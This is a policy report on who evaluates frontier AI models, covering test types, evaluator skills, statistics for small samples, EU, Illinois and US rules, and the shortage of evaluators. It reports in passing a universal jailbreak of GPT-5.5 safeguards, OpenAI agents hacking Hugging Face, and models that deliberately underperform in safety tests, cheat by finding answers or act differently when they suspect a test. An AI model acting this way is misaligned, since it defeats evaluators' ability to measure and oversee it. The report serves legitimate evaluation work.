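# Widening the pool of experts who can evaluate advanced AI models

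## What model evaluation is and who does it today

Model evaluation is the structured testing of an AI model to establish what it can do, what it tends to do, and what its developer can prevent it from doing. This report covers the most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Nobody can tell what a model can do by reading its code, so people test it under controlled conditions. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and with what protections, and governments use them to judge which new risks to prepare for.

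Several related terms overlap with "model evaluation". Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, reserve "verification" for checking a particular claim, such as how much computing power a company used in training, and "audit" for a systematic examination of a company's activities, records and technology. An audit may include evaluations, but evaluating a model does not by itself involve examining the company that built it. "AI assurance" is the broadest term and covers all the work of measuring whether AI systems and their makers deserve trust, and telling others the results.

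Showing that a model has a dangerous ability is much easier than showing that it lacks one. A low score may only mean that the testers phrased their questions badly or gave the model too few tools. Evaluators therefore put a lot of effort into elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its best in a test. Even so, the science is too young for an outside test to certify a system as safe, according to *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models.

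### Four kinds of test

The cheapest kind of evaluation is the automated capability test. In the simplest version, evaluators give the model a set of questions, and a second language model marks the answers using a marking scheme that a subject expert wrote. UK AISI also makes heavy use of "capture the flag" challenges, a more elaborate version borrowed from computer security. Evaluators hide a "flag" somewhere in a computer system and give the model software tools, and the model succeeds if it finds the flag. These tests are quick to repeat across many models and subjects, but they do not resemble ordinary use, and the institute warns against making strong claims based on them alone.

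In red-teaming, people probe a model adversarially. An expert may start with an open-ended goal, such as "make a lot of money", and explore how far the model will go in pursuing it. Or the expert may work through the steps of a set scenario, such as committing a specific crime, and note where the model helps. This gives much more detail than a score does, but it takes many hours of experts' time, and testers usually run each scenario only once.

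In a human uplift study, researchers measure how much a model helps people with a task. One group attempts the task with the model, another attempts it with existing tools such as internet search, and the difference between their results is the uplift. When the concern is misuse, researchers have to choose harmless tasks that still indicate how much the model would help with harmful ones. These studies are slow and cannot cover every subject, but they are particularly useful for helping evaluators decide what score on an automated test should cause concern.

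A safeguard test is an attempt to defeat the protections a developer has placed around a model. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* describes a recent case in which UK AISI's experts took six hours to find a "universal jailbreak", a technique for bypassing the safeguards on the more dangerous hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI claims that it has fixed the problem and that its own outside testers confirmed the fix. UK AISI could not properly test the final version, so the public has only the company's account of whether the fix worked.

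These categories overlap, since red-teaming is a method that evaluators often use to test safeguards. There are also other kinds, such as propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as deceiving its user, rather than whether it can. In practice, the kinds differ in how much human labour they need. UK AISI estimates that a round of automated tests takes a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting, while full expert red-teaming with an uplift study takes several weeks. Brundage and colleagues report that outside evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks with a model and often get only days, which rules out much of the slower work unless enough skilled people are available at the right time.

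### First, second and third party

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) classify evaluators by their contractual relationship with the developer of the model they test. The developer's own staff are the first party, an assessor under contract to the developer is a second party, and a researcher with no such contract is a third party. Many writers use "third party" for any outside body, so the term alone does not show whether a contract exists. "External evaluator" covers both second and third parties.

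Longpre and Appel acknowledge grey areas along this spectrum. METR, a non-profit best known for measuring how well models carry out long tasks on their own, is in one of them. It accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and to tokens, the units in which developers bill for use. METR marks its reports either "Partnership" or "No company involvement", so its place on the spectrum changes from one evaluation to the next. In its list of evaluations, the September 2026 report on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 has the first label and the June 2025 report on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen has the second. Its August 2026 inquiry into the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by OpenAI's agents is marked "Partnership", although the title includes the word "independent".

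METR's labels are at least public. Brundage and colleagues note that most evaluations involving non-public information take place under confidential contracts negotiated case by case, so a reader usually cannot tell how much control the developer had over scope or publication. Refusing payment does not remove the developer's influence either, because an evaluator who hopes to test the next model before its release has a reason to stay on good terms with the company that controls access.

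A third party in the strict sense does not raise that worry. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, lists further advantages: far more people can take part, they bring expertise that developers lack, and they can respond quickly when a problem emerges. It criticises policy discussion for focusing on pre-release tests by developers and their contractors. The criticism is fair, though most of these advantages apply to testing after release, because a researcher with an ordinary customer's access cannot examine a model before then.

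### Who does the work now

Developers do most model evaluation themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have internal evaluation teams with more computing power, more staff and deeper access than any outsider. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry association of leading developers, describes a typical process in which internal teams first assess what a model can do and then assess the measures meant to contain it, while outsiders may confirm or supplement their findings "where appropriate". In 2025 the rivals OpenAI and Anthropic also acted as external evaluators by testing each other's models. At a university workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, head of the non-profit Humane Intelligence, objected that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

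Government institutes are the largest outside evaluators. Besides UK AISI, they include the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and France's national institute, INESIA. Government institutes can use secret intelligence about who might misuse a model and how, which private evaluators generally cannot. CAISI and UK AISI have both tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, with the developers' agreement. Brundage and colleagues credit the two institutes with finding safety problems that the developers then fixed.

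The non-profits tend to specialise. METR concentrates on what models can do autonomously, Apollo Research on deception, and SecureBio on biological risks, while Transluce favours methods that require access to a model's internal workings. Philanthropy and company payments fund them in varying proportions. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic funding unpredictable and insufficient for a field that has to grow.

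Among commercial evaluators, Irregular tested the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5, and Gray Swan and Haize Labs test how well safeguards hold up under attack. Scale AI, which also sells training data to AI developers, became an approved evaluator for CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. Developers of any size could have Scale test their models and then choose whether to share the results with the institute. Scale said this would save the government the cost of building its own testing infrastructure.

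Academic groups mostly work with publicly available models and put much of their effort into the quality of the tests themselves. Princeton's HAL group compares the performance of AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. EvalEval, a research coalition that held a workshop at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, studies the flaws of existing evaluations and the lack of agreement on how to document what a test is good for. Academics, often working with campaign groups, were auditing narrower algorithms well before anyone specialised in frontier models.

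### How these bodies came about

That specialism is only a few years old. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) began in 2022 as ARC Evals, according to its early announcements, including *ARC Evals is now METR*. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small organisation for theoretical research on AI safety under Paul Christiano, hired Beth Barnes that year and set up the group to explore independent evaluation of the most advanced models. It appears to have been the first group with that purpose. METR dates its plan to leave ARC to September 2023 and its new name to December of that year.

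Governments followed almost immediately. Britain began building its evaluation team in November 2023 at the AI Safety Institute, which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The British and American institutes signed a memorandum of understanding and began arranging joint tests.

In November 2024 a wider group formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose ten members are the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. Brundage and colleagues list all of them except the United States as participants in a joint exercise on testing AI agents, announced in July 2025.

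The network met in San Diego in December 2025 and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's press release announcing the change, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributes it to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The discussions were mostly about evaluation methods. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members agreed, for instance, that evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they begin, but participants disagreed on how flexible a standard reporting template should be.

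In 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science turned some of this into guidance for outside evaluators. Its *Best Practice* document covers only automated tests that someone else has already built, because the network thinks newcomers will probably start there. It leaves out red-teaming, uplift studies and the interpretation of results. Member institutes have worked on other practical problems separately. UK AISI points to a Canadian paper on how much evaluators should disclose and a French paper on what to prioritise when time, access and expertise are limited.

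Private evaluators organised themselves in the same month as the San Diego meeting. The AI Evaluator Forum, which exists so that evaluation organisations can coordinate on shared standards, began in December 2025 with eight founding members:

- Transluce
- METR
- RAND, an American policy research institute
- AVERI
- SecureBio
- Princeton HAL
- The Collective Intelligence Project
- Meridian Labs

All eight are in the United States or the United Kingdom. None of the founders is a developer, a government institute or one of the commercial firms named above. The forum has issued its first statement of standards, AEF-1. AVERI was also new. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* reports that Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy at OpenAI, formed it to develop standards for AI audits.

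The best available estimate of the field's size comes from Brundage and colleagues, who say the specialised non-profits and government institutes together probably have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI. They base this on public figures, which show more than 100 technical staff at UK AISI, 21 to 50 people at METR, and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. The estimate is rough and leaves out the developers' own teams, and several of its authors work for evaluators that would benefit from expansion. But the component figures are small enough that the field would still be small even if the estimate were off by a lot.

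The work is spreading beyond testing new models. Since October 2025, METR has reviewed Anthropic's own risk reports, tested the company's system for monitoring its internal AI agents by attacking it, and investigated the Hugging Face incident. Brundage and colleagues conclude that the existing organisations could not meet the demand if every frontier developer asked for the deepest form of audit, but that lighter checks on all frontier developers are probably feasible. Some laws now require tests of advanced models, and it is not yet clear who will carry them out as the requirements grow.

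## What a competent evaluator must be able to do

Even a simple automated test requires several kinds of skill. The July 2026 *Best Practice* guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science breaks such a test into steps, from setting an objective to investigating odd results. An imaginary case shows what each step demands. A government department hires a small firm to find out whether a new model is better at graduate-level science than its predecessor. The firm has found a public set of 300 questions it could use.

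### Choosing what to measure

The firm should start by asking what the department will do with the results. In UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the French institute INESIA recommends that evaluators with limited resources first work out which decision their results will inform and which results would change it. A set of exam questions is a sensible test if the department worries about students cheating in exams, but it covers only a small part of the problem if the worry is that untrained people could run a chemistry laboratory with the model's help.

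The network uses the term "measurement construct" for the ability an evaluator sets out to measure. It advises evaluators to define the construct precisely before testing, state what the definition leaves out, and measure the components of a skill separately. For instance, a science question with a complicated diagram also tests the ability to read diagrams, so a model could fail it without being weak at science. Psychometrics, the study of how to measure mental abilities, deals with this kind of problem, so the evaluator needs some training in it, as well as enough knowledge of the subject to judge the questions. A novice is likely to skip defining the construct and pick a well-known benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) with "science" in its name.

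Reading the questions themselves protects well against that mistake. The newsletter issue *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes a study in which DeepMind researchers found 740 near-duplicates, 212 of them exact copies, in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models. Anyone who only counted the questions would overestimate how much the exam covers.

The firm also has to check that the questions are hard enough. If every strong model gets nearly full marks, the benchmark is saturated and cannot show which of two strong models is better. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports an analysis of 60 benchmarks that found half were saturated. In that analysis, keeping the questions secret did not reliably prevent saturation, but secrecy does make it less likely that the questions were in a model's training data and that the model is repeating memorized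 answers. The firm's 300 questions are public, so it cannot rule out memorization.

### Writing the protocol

The evaluation protocol sets out which questions the firm will use, how it will word the prompts, how it will query the models and how it will mark the answers. Writing one takes skill in experimental design, and the difficult part is deciding what to hold constant. The marking should be the same for every model, but the same prompt may suit one model and handicap another. In the network's view, whether to use the same prompt therefore depends on the purpose of the test, and evaluators who want to know what each model can do may need to adapt the prompt to each. A novice who standardises everything can instead measure how well each model handles one person's phrasing.

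Phrasing can have a large effect on scores. Apollo Research cites a 2023 paper in which subtle changes in prompt formatting shifted the scores of some open-source models by up to 76 percentage points. It also cites a post by Anthropic reporting that trivial changes, such as an extra space before an answer, shifted scores by about 5 points. These figures are a reason to check for the problem, but they are a poor guide to its current size because the models in the 2023 paper are now several generations old.

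Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but a language model that marks open-ended answers may be biased. The June newsletter describes EUDAIMONIA, a test of how well models avoid acting like clingy romantic partners. A Claude Opus model made every judgement about violations, and Claude models came top in four of the nine categories. They may have deserved to, but the scores alone can't show whether the judge favours models from its own family. The network recommends that evaluators have people mark a representative sample of the answers and compare their marks with the model's.

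Because automatic marking is convenient, evaluators may also drift towards testing abilities that a machine can score easily instead of the ones the client asked about. In the imaginary case, the firm might drop questions that require an explanation because multiple-choice questions are cheaper to mark.

### Getting the model's best performance

Elicitation depends most on practical experience with language models. The evaluator has to know which settings affect performance and try them systematically. Many models let the user choose how much "reasoning" they do before answering, and more reasoning usually raises both the score and the cost. The company that hosts a model can matter too, since some hosts run a compressed version or limit how much text it can take in. Safeguards are another common source of error, because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it. A novice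 who counts refusals as wrong answers will underestimate the model.

An evaluator can also overdo elicitation. The network suggests dividing the questions into three separate sets, with a handful for exploring, 70 to 80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and 20 to 30% for the final score. With 300 questions, the firm might explore with 5, tune on 220 and keep 75 for the end. According to the network, tuning on the questions that produce the final score is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Suppose the firm tries twenty equally good prompts. One will get the highest score by luck, and reporting that score would overstate the model's ability. Testing the chosen prompt on fresh questions avoids this bias, because the firm didn't use those questions to choose it.

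Dividing the questions this way makes the score less precise. If a model's true accuracy is around 60%, a score based on 75 questions has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, so the firm could easily miss a real improvement of 5 points. With 200 questions, the margin would be about 7 points. The network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and says the number of questions in each set usually matters more. The firm might reasonably tune on fewer questions than the guide suggests, or look for more questions, but a novice who follows the percentages mechanically would do neither.

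### Coding, running and debugging

Writing the code for an evaluation is ordinary software engineering. Good practice includes labelling each version, building the test from separate parts, and documenting what each part does. Beginners often write a one-off script, change it halfway through the project, and then cannot tell which version produced which score. Evaluators can avoid writing much of the code themselves by using existing software such as UK AISI's Inspect or Singapore's Moonshot, which handle queries, errors and record-keeping.

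Running the test takes care and thorough record-keeping. The firm should try a few questions and confirm that the software is recording everything before it pays for the full run. It should keep every prompt and answer, along with the model version, the host and the settings. A novice tends to run the whole test at once and keep only the average score. If that score looks wrong, the firm has already spent its budget and has no individual answers to check.

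Debugging is probably the hardest step to learn, because a wrong score looks just like a right one. Evaluators have to read the transcripts, the full records of what the model wrote and did, and know what to look for. A model may score high because it searched for the answers online or found them in a file the testers had left behind, or low because its answers were in the wrong format or the hosting company had a fault. The network recommends comparing early results with scores published by the developer or others and investigating any large gap. When there are too many transcripts to read, evaluators can have another model scan them for signs of cheating, as long as people check a sample of its findings.

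A model may behave differently when something in its instructions suggests a test, which is a problem even for skilled evaluators. According to the February newsletter, the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* points to evidence of models deliberately underperforming in safety tests. Evaluators can report the cases in which a model writes that it suspects a test, but a model that doesn't write this may still suspect one. Researchers are still working on how to measure such unspoken awareness.

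### Reporting, and what ten runs can show

The network's guide stops before the interpretation of results. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) goes further in its draft guidance, AI 800-2. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes analysis and reporting as the draft guidance's third and final stage.

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the country's industry department, ISED, Canada's AI Safety Institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible by default, so that readers can judge the quality of a test and other evaluators can repeat it where feasible. According to UK AISI, the Canadian institute makes exceptions for material that would help an attacker, such as test questions on chemical weapons or the details of a working jailbreak. A good report writer therefore needs some understanding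 of security as well as the ability to write clearly. Beginners' most common mistake is to claim too much. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that results mean much outside the specific settings of the test.

It is especially easy to claim too much from small samples. A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which testers measure how far a model can get. In UK AISI's cyber-range results of May 2026, one model finished 6 of 10 runs and another finished 3 of 10. These samples are too small to show that the first model is twice as good as the second.

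A confidence interval shows how uncertain each result is. The Wilson interval is a common choice for small numbers of successes and failures. If p is the observed success rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the two ends of the interval are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 6 successes in 10 runs, Wilson's formula gives 57% plus or minus 26 points, or about 31 to 83%. For 3 in 10, it gives about 11 to 60%. The simpler formula in many introductory textbooks is unreliable when the success rate is near 0 or 100%. If a model succeeded in all ten runs, the simpler formula would give an interval of zero width, as if ten runs had proved that the model never fails. Wilson's formula would give about 72 to 100%.

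The two intervals in the cyber example overlap a great deal, but overlap alone does not prove that the models are equally good, so a careful evaluator would also test the difference directly. If the models were equally good and had nine successes in twenty runs between them, the chance of a gap at least this large, in either direction, would be about 37% by Fisher's exact test. These ten runs of each model therefore do not show which is better.

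Planning can prevent this problem. If the true success rates were 60% and 30%, an evaluator would need about 42 runs of each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. The network recommends doing this calculation, called a power analysis, before deciding how large a test to run. Ten runs may still be enough to show that a model can finish the exercise, since that takes only one genuine success. For some safety decisions, this matters more than the ranking.

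### What practitioners say the job requires

People in the wider AI assurance trade list rather different skills. In *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 professionals and experts for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group. They included outside auditors and model evaluators, people from technical standards bodies, and people who train or certify others. The researchers asked what AI assurance is for, what part an outside profession could play in it, and what it needs to work well.

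The interviewees agreed that evaluators need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management. Legal fluency lets them work out which duties apply to a system and what evidence would show that its owner has met them. Risk management experience helps them judge whether a company has sensible ways of finding and controlling hazards. Neither of the last two features much in the network's guide, mainly because the firm in the imaginary case is testing a model, while the interviewees saw their task as assessing organisations as well as systems.

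Few people are likely to be strong in all three areas, so it makes more sense to look for a team that covers them than for one person who does. The interviewees supported formal recognition for teams as well as for individuals. They disagreed about how much of each skill assessors need and how assessors should apply these skills. This leaves much undecided for anyone writing a job description or designing a course, since "technical knowledge" could mean the ability to read a test report critically or to build the test.

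Groves and colleagues recommend that the field separate the skills every assessor needs from those specific to a particular setting. They argue that risk management is useful everywhere, while someone assessing AI in finance needs different knowledge from someone assessing it on social media. This is sensible, but the study's support for it is limited. Fifteen interviews can reveal a range of opinion without showing how common each opinion is. They record what practitioners believe matters, and the researchers did not test whether assessors with these skills find more faults than assessors without them.

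### Looking for agreement on good practice

A project called Evals-Consensus has tried to find out what a larger group of people can agree on. It uses the Delphi method, in which panel members give their opinions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the group said. The method suits subjects on which experts have plenty of experience but little firm evidence. The organisers registered their plan in advance and sought participants from governance, policy, academia, industry and evaluation practice, according to the February issue of AI Evaluation Digest.

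By June 2026 the project had published its first guidance, after the Delphi process and a public consultation. The guidance recommends shared practices for constructing, documenting, maintaining, using and reporting evaluations. Individuals and organisations from several countries signed a statement in support. AI Evaluation Digest describes the signatures as a sign of support across sectors.

That support makes evaluators more likely to adopt the practices, but it is weaker evidence that the practices produce accurate results. People could nominate themselves for the panel through the project's website, and those who did may already have favoured common standards.

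Another way to identify good practice is to collect what researchers have already recommended. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) searched academic databases for papers on evaluating and auditing AI, limiting one search to 2020–2025, and selected those that contained recommendations about practice. Two reviewers took part in the selection, and the paper sought feedback from other experts to reduce bias. Such a review can recover advice that a panel might forget, but it also reflects the interests of the people who publish on the subject, many of whom are machine-learning researchers.

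### How broad the expertise has to be

Few people argue openly that machine-learning skill is all an evaluator needs, but the assumption is easier to find in everyday practice. According to *Reality Check* (2025), machine-learning researchers rely mainly on benchmarks, which work well for "first-order" questions about what a system can do. Other disciplines study how AI affects people, organisations and society, and the paper describes this work as fragmented, with no common set of tools.

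Several US bills and laws use the term "independent verification organisation" (IVO) for an approved outside evaluator of AI. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that an IVO's evaluation should cover much more than the model. They say it should assess a particular system in a particular use, and that its findings should not carry over automatically to another workplace or group of users. Its records would state who uses the system, whom it affects and which decisions remain with people. A machine-learning engineer could not fill in such a record alone, because it would take knowledge of the sector, some social-science training and familiarity with the place where people use the system.

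Two other publications reach similar conclusions. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, argue that governments should base their oversight of AI on continuing, legally grounded evaluation instead of one-off or purely technical tests. Chowdhury and Kumar, in *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, want AI evaluators to learn from user-experience research, which has established methods for studying how people use a product at each stage of its development. Rumman Chowdhury co-wrote both this article and the IVO paper, so the two are not independent endorsements. The IVO paper's four authors all belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, which could benefit if lawmakers adopted their broader view of evaluation work.

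The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks each frontier developer to admit several evaluation organisations that cover different risks, each with deep technical expertise in its own area. Each organisation can then specialise, as long as the group as a whole is broad.

A human uplift study in biology is a good test of these positions because machine-learning skill might seem to matter most in this kind of frontier-model testing. Machine-learning specialists have to set up the model and make sure that its safeguards do not hide what it can do. Biologists have to choose the harmless stand-in tasks, because they know where real laboratory work goes wrong, and help with a step that everyone finds easy is not worth much.

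The choice of participants matters just as much. A working group of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, plans to separate cases in which AI lowers the barrier for people with less expertise from cases in which it extends what capable people can do (NTI, 2026). A trial with undergraduates cannot show how much AI helps trained virologists, or vice versa. Someone also has to recruit enough participants, assign them at random and deal with those who drop out. Researchers in medicine and psychology do this routinely, but an engineer who has only run benchmarks may never have done it, so even here machine-learning skill is necessary but far from sufficient.

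A hiring tool needs a different balance between recall, the share of good applicants it finds, and precision, the share of those it passes who are good. Suppose 200 people apply for a job and 40 of them would do it well. On a lenient setting, the tool passes 60 applicants, including 36 of the 40, so its recall is 90% and its precision is 60%. On a strict setting, it passes 25 applicants, 22 of them good, so recall falls to 55% and precision rises to 88%. The network uses hiring to illustrate that the better setting depends on what the employer wants. An evaluator who can calculate both figures still has to understand the business to choose a setting.

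The calculation also depends on knowing who the 40 good applicants are. Employers see how the people they hired perform but almost never learn how the rejected applicants would have done. This missing information is a standard problem in social science. There are also legal questions, such as whether the tool passes men and women at different rates and whether the employer can justify the difference. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, is among the rules that Groves and colleagues say have created demand for AI assurance. Evaluators also need local knowledge, because recruiters may follow the tool's score in one office and ignore it in another.

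Machine-learning skill is still useful for evaluating the hiring tool, for example to check whether a CV's layout changes its score, but it is a smaller part of the job than in the biology study. Kalkar and colleagues note that an employer might use the same model to screen applicants and to draft emails, and that only the screening might need an independent evaluation. Much of the dispute over breadth therefore depends on what the evaluator is supposed to make a claim about. The skills in the network's guide are enough for an evaluator who reports only that a model scored 70% on a set of science questions, but telling an employer that a hiring tool is fair, or a government that a model will not help a novice make a weapon, requires colleagues from other fields.

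## Why governments want more evaluators

Governments disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but many of them want better tests of it. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a guest article on the OECD's AI policy website, counts 11 jurisdictions with an AI safety institute or a similar body that tests models. It lists "qualified examiners" among the things a good evaluation system needs. The argument for having more of these examiners has four premises:

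- Public decisions now depend on evaluations.
- Developers' own tests are not enough for those decisions.
- Too few qualified people work outside the developers.
- More of them would produce better evidence.

### Public decisions that depend on evaluations

The European Union has written outside evaluation into its rules. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models that pose "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) describes how developers can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but Brundage and colleagues say that developers who sign and comply are presumed to conform with the Act. Many had signed by January 2026, though Meta and the Chinese developers had not.

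Every developer that signs the Code must consider four risks: loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents. The developer tests its model, decides whether each risk is acceptable, and reports to the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces these rules. Independent external evaluators must also test the model. They need expertise in the risk, experience evaluating models, good information security, and financial independence from the developer. The developer must give them enough access and time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.

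A developer does not need outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the new model is no riskier than one the developer has already assessed. Among other things, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks. The second is when the developer looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to appoint one. The search has to start early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days. If the search fails, the developer must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. The clause does not quantify that uncertainty, so a shortage of evaluators could allow a model onto the market that only its developer has tested.

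The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* reported that the Code's first draft asked for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". The think tank interface's *Position Statement* recommended making third-party assessment the default, because certain demand would encourage new evaluation organisations to enter the market. Because the field was so young, it also recommended an exemption, available only after a four-week search. The final text resembles this compromise, but demand becomes less certain the easier it is for developers to use the exemption.

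The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it goes further than the California and New York laws by requiring an independent audit every year. The Act applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. From January 2028, these developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, and hire an outside auditor to check that they comply with the law, including by following their own framework.

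The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The audit clause has no exemption for a developer that cannot find a qualified auditor, so qualified auditors need to be available within about 18 months of the law's signing.

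The US federal government has so far relied on voluntary testing. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for building an evaluation ecosystem, according to the *five-step roadmap*, and a June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework for the government to test frontier models. CAISI has added agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft to its earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would require large developers to undergo an outside assessment every six months. Kalkar and colleagues also cite a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll in which 86% of Americans favoured mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if they slowed development.

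None of these measures sets a pass mark that every model has to reach. European developers judge for themselves whether their models' risks are acceptable, the Illinois auditor checks compliance and need not test a model, and US federal testing is voluntary. But a developer that relies on a faulty test may still release a dangerous model, and a regulator who reads its report may repeat the mistake. The Illinois auditor also has to check whether a company carried out the risk assessments it promised, which is difficult for someone who cannot tell a careful evaluation from a careless one.

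### Why developers' own tests are not enough

The law firm Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), describes the Illinois law as part of a move from disclosure to verification. Earlier rules in California and New York mostly require developers to assess their own risks and publish information about them. The objection to relying on self-assessment is that AI companies gain the most from advanced models, which gives them a conflict of interest whenever they develop, run or interpret tests of their own models (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*).

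The resulting bias need not be deliberate. A team under pressure to launch may cut elicitation short once it gets a reassuring score.

Making companies publish more would help only up to a point. Brundage and colleagues argue that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and require expertise to interpret, so outside experts need access to information that the public can't see. They also cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning against letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work, because commercial pressure at Boeing overrode safety concerns.

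Voluntary outside testing also does not reach every company. OpenAI and Anthropic have continuing relationships with external evaluators, but Brundage and colleagues found that Meta, Mistral and xAI were less consistent. The researchers knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before release.

Developers can reply that they understand their models better than anyone else, and that an outsider with a week's access may produce worse evidence than their own staff. Thurnherr and colleagues accept much of this, listing high expertise and low cost as advantages of letting companies develop evaluations.

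This is a good reason to keep the developers' tests, and the EU Code does so by requiring outside evaluation in addition to internal evaluation. Outsiders can also contribute things that developers lack. For example, a test of whether a model could help a novice to engineer a pathogen might draw on classified data about existing engineered pathogens. A second team may also notice an honest mistake that the first team missed. But outside evaluators can have their own conflicts of interest, especially if they depend on repeat business from developers, so adding them does not guarantee impartial results.

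### How many people could do the work

Brundage and colleagues estimate that a few hundred full-time staff work at the specialised non-profits and government institutes. UK AISI, which has annual funding of £66 million, employs a large part of them. CAISI, its US counterpart, has substantially fewer resources, even though most of the leading developers are American.

Not all of these people are available to test the next model. Some do research or build new tests, and a specialist in deception cannot simply replace a virologist. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators already have to choose between possible assessments, considering how risky a system is and how much they would learn from testing it. This is better evidence of a shortage than the headcount, because it shows that evaluators are turning down work they might otherwise do.

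Governments have particular trouble hiring and keeping people who can evaluate advanced AI models. Brundage and colleagues consider it critical that a body overseeing AI auditors pay more than government salaries, because it would compete with a lucrative industry for talent. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that exempting such a body from government salary caps may be wise. They describe the pool of qualified evaluators as small and say that it overlaps heavily with the staff of frontier companies and the evaluators those companies hire. The number of independent evaluators is therefore smaller still.

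Legal risk could reduce the supply further. An auditor has much less money than a developer or an insurer, but might face a lawsuit if a critical report damages a developer's share price. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may therefore refuse to assess the highest-risk systems. They recommend carefully limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, which could increase the amount of useful work without adding evaluators.

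But the headcount leaves out many people who could contribute. Academic researchers already have many of the technical skills, and Brundage and colleagues doubt that the field can grow quickly enough without these researchers. Large audit firms could supply staff who know how to examine a company's records and controls. The paper also recommends funding regular estimates of how much auditing the field can do and how quickly that capacity is growing, so that lawmakers do not require more auditing than the market can deliver.

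### A worked example of demand

An invented example shows how many evaluators might be needed. Suppose that ten developers each release three models a year, and that evaluators test every model for five kinds of risk. If each risk takes 12 person-weeks, the year's work is:

10 developers × 3 releases × 5 risks × 12 person-weeks = 1,800 person-weeks

A full-time evaluator who works 45 weeks a year could do 45 person-weeks of this work, so it would take 40 people if it arrived evenly throughout the year. But a single release needs 60 person-weeks of testing, and if the developer allows three weeks, 20 people have to work on it at once. Three releases at the same time would need 60 people.

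The table shows what happens when one of the figures changes and the others stay the same.

| Change | Person-weeks a year | Full-time staff on average | Staff for one release | Staff for three at once |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original example | 1,800 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| 5 developers | 900 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| 6 releases a year each | 3,600 | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| 4 person-weeks per risk | 600 | 13 | 7 | 20 |
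| 48 person-weeks per risk | 7,200 | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| 1 week for testing | 1,800 | 40 | 60 | 180 |
| 4 weeks for testing | 1,800 | 40 | 15 | 45 |

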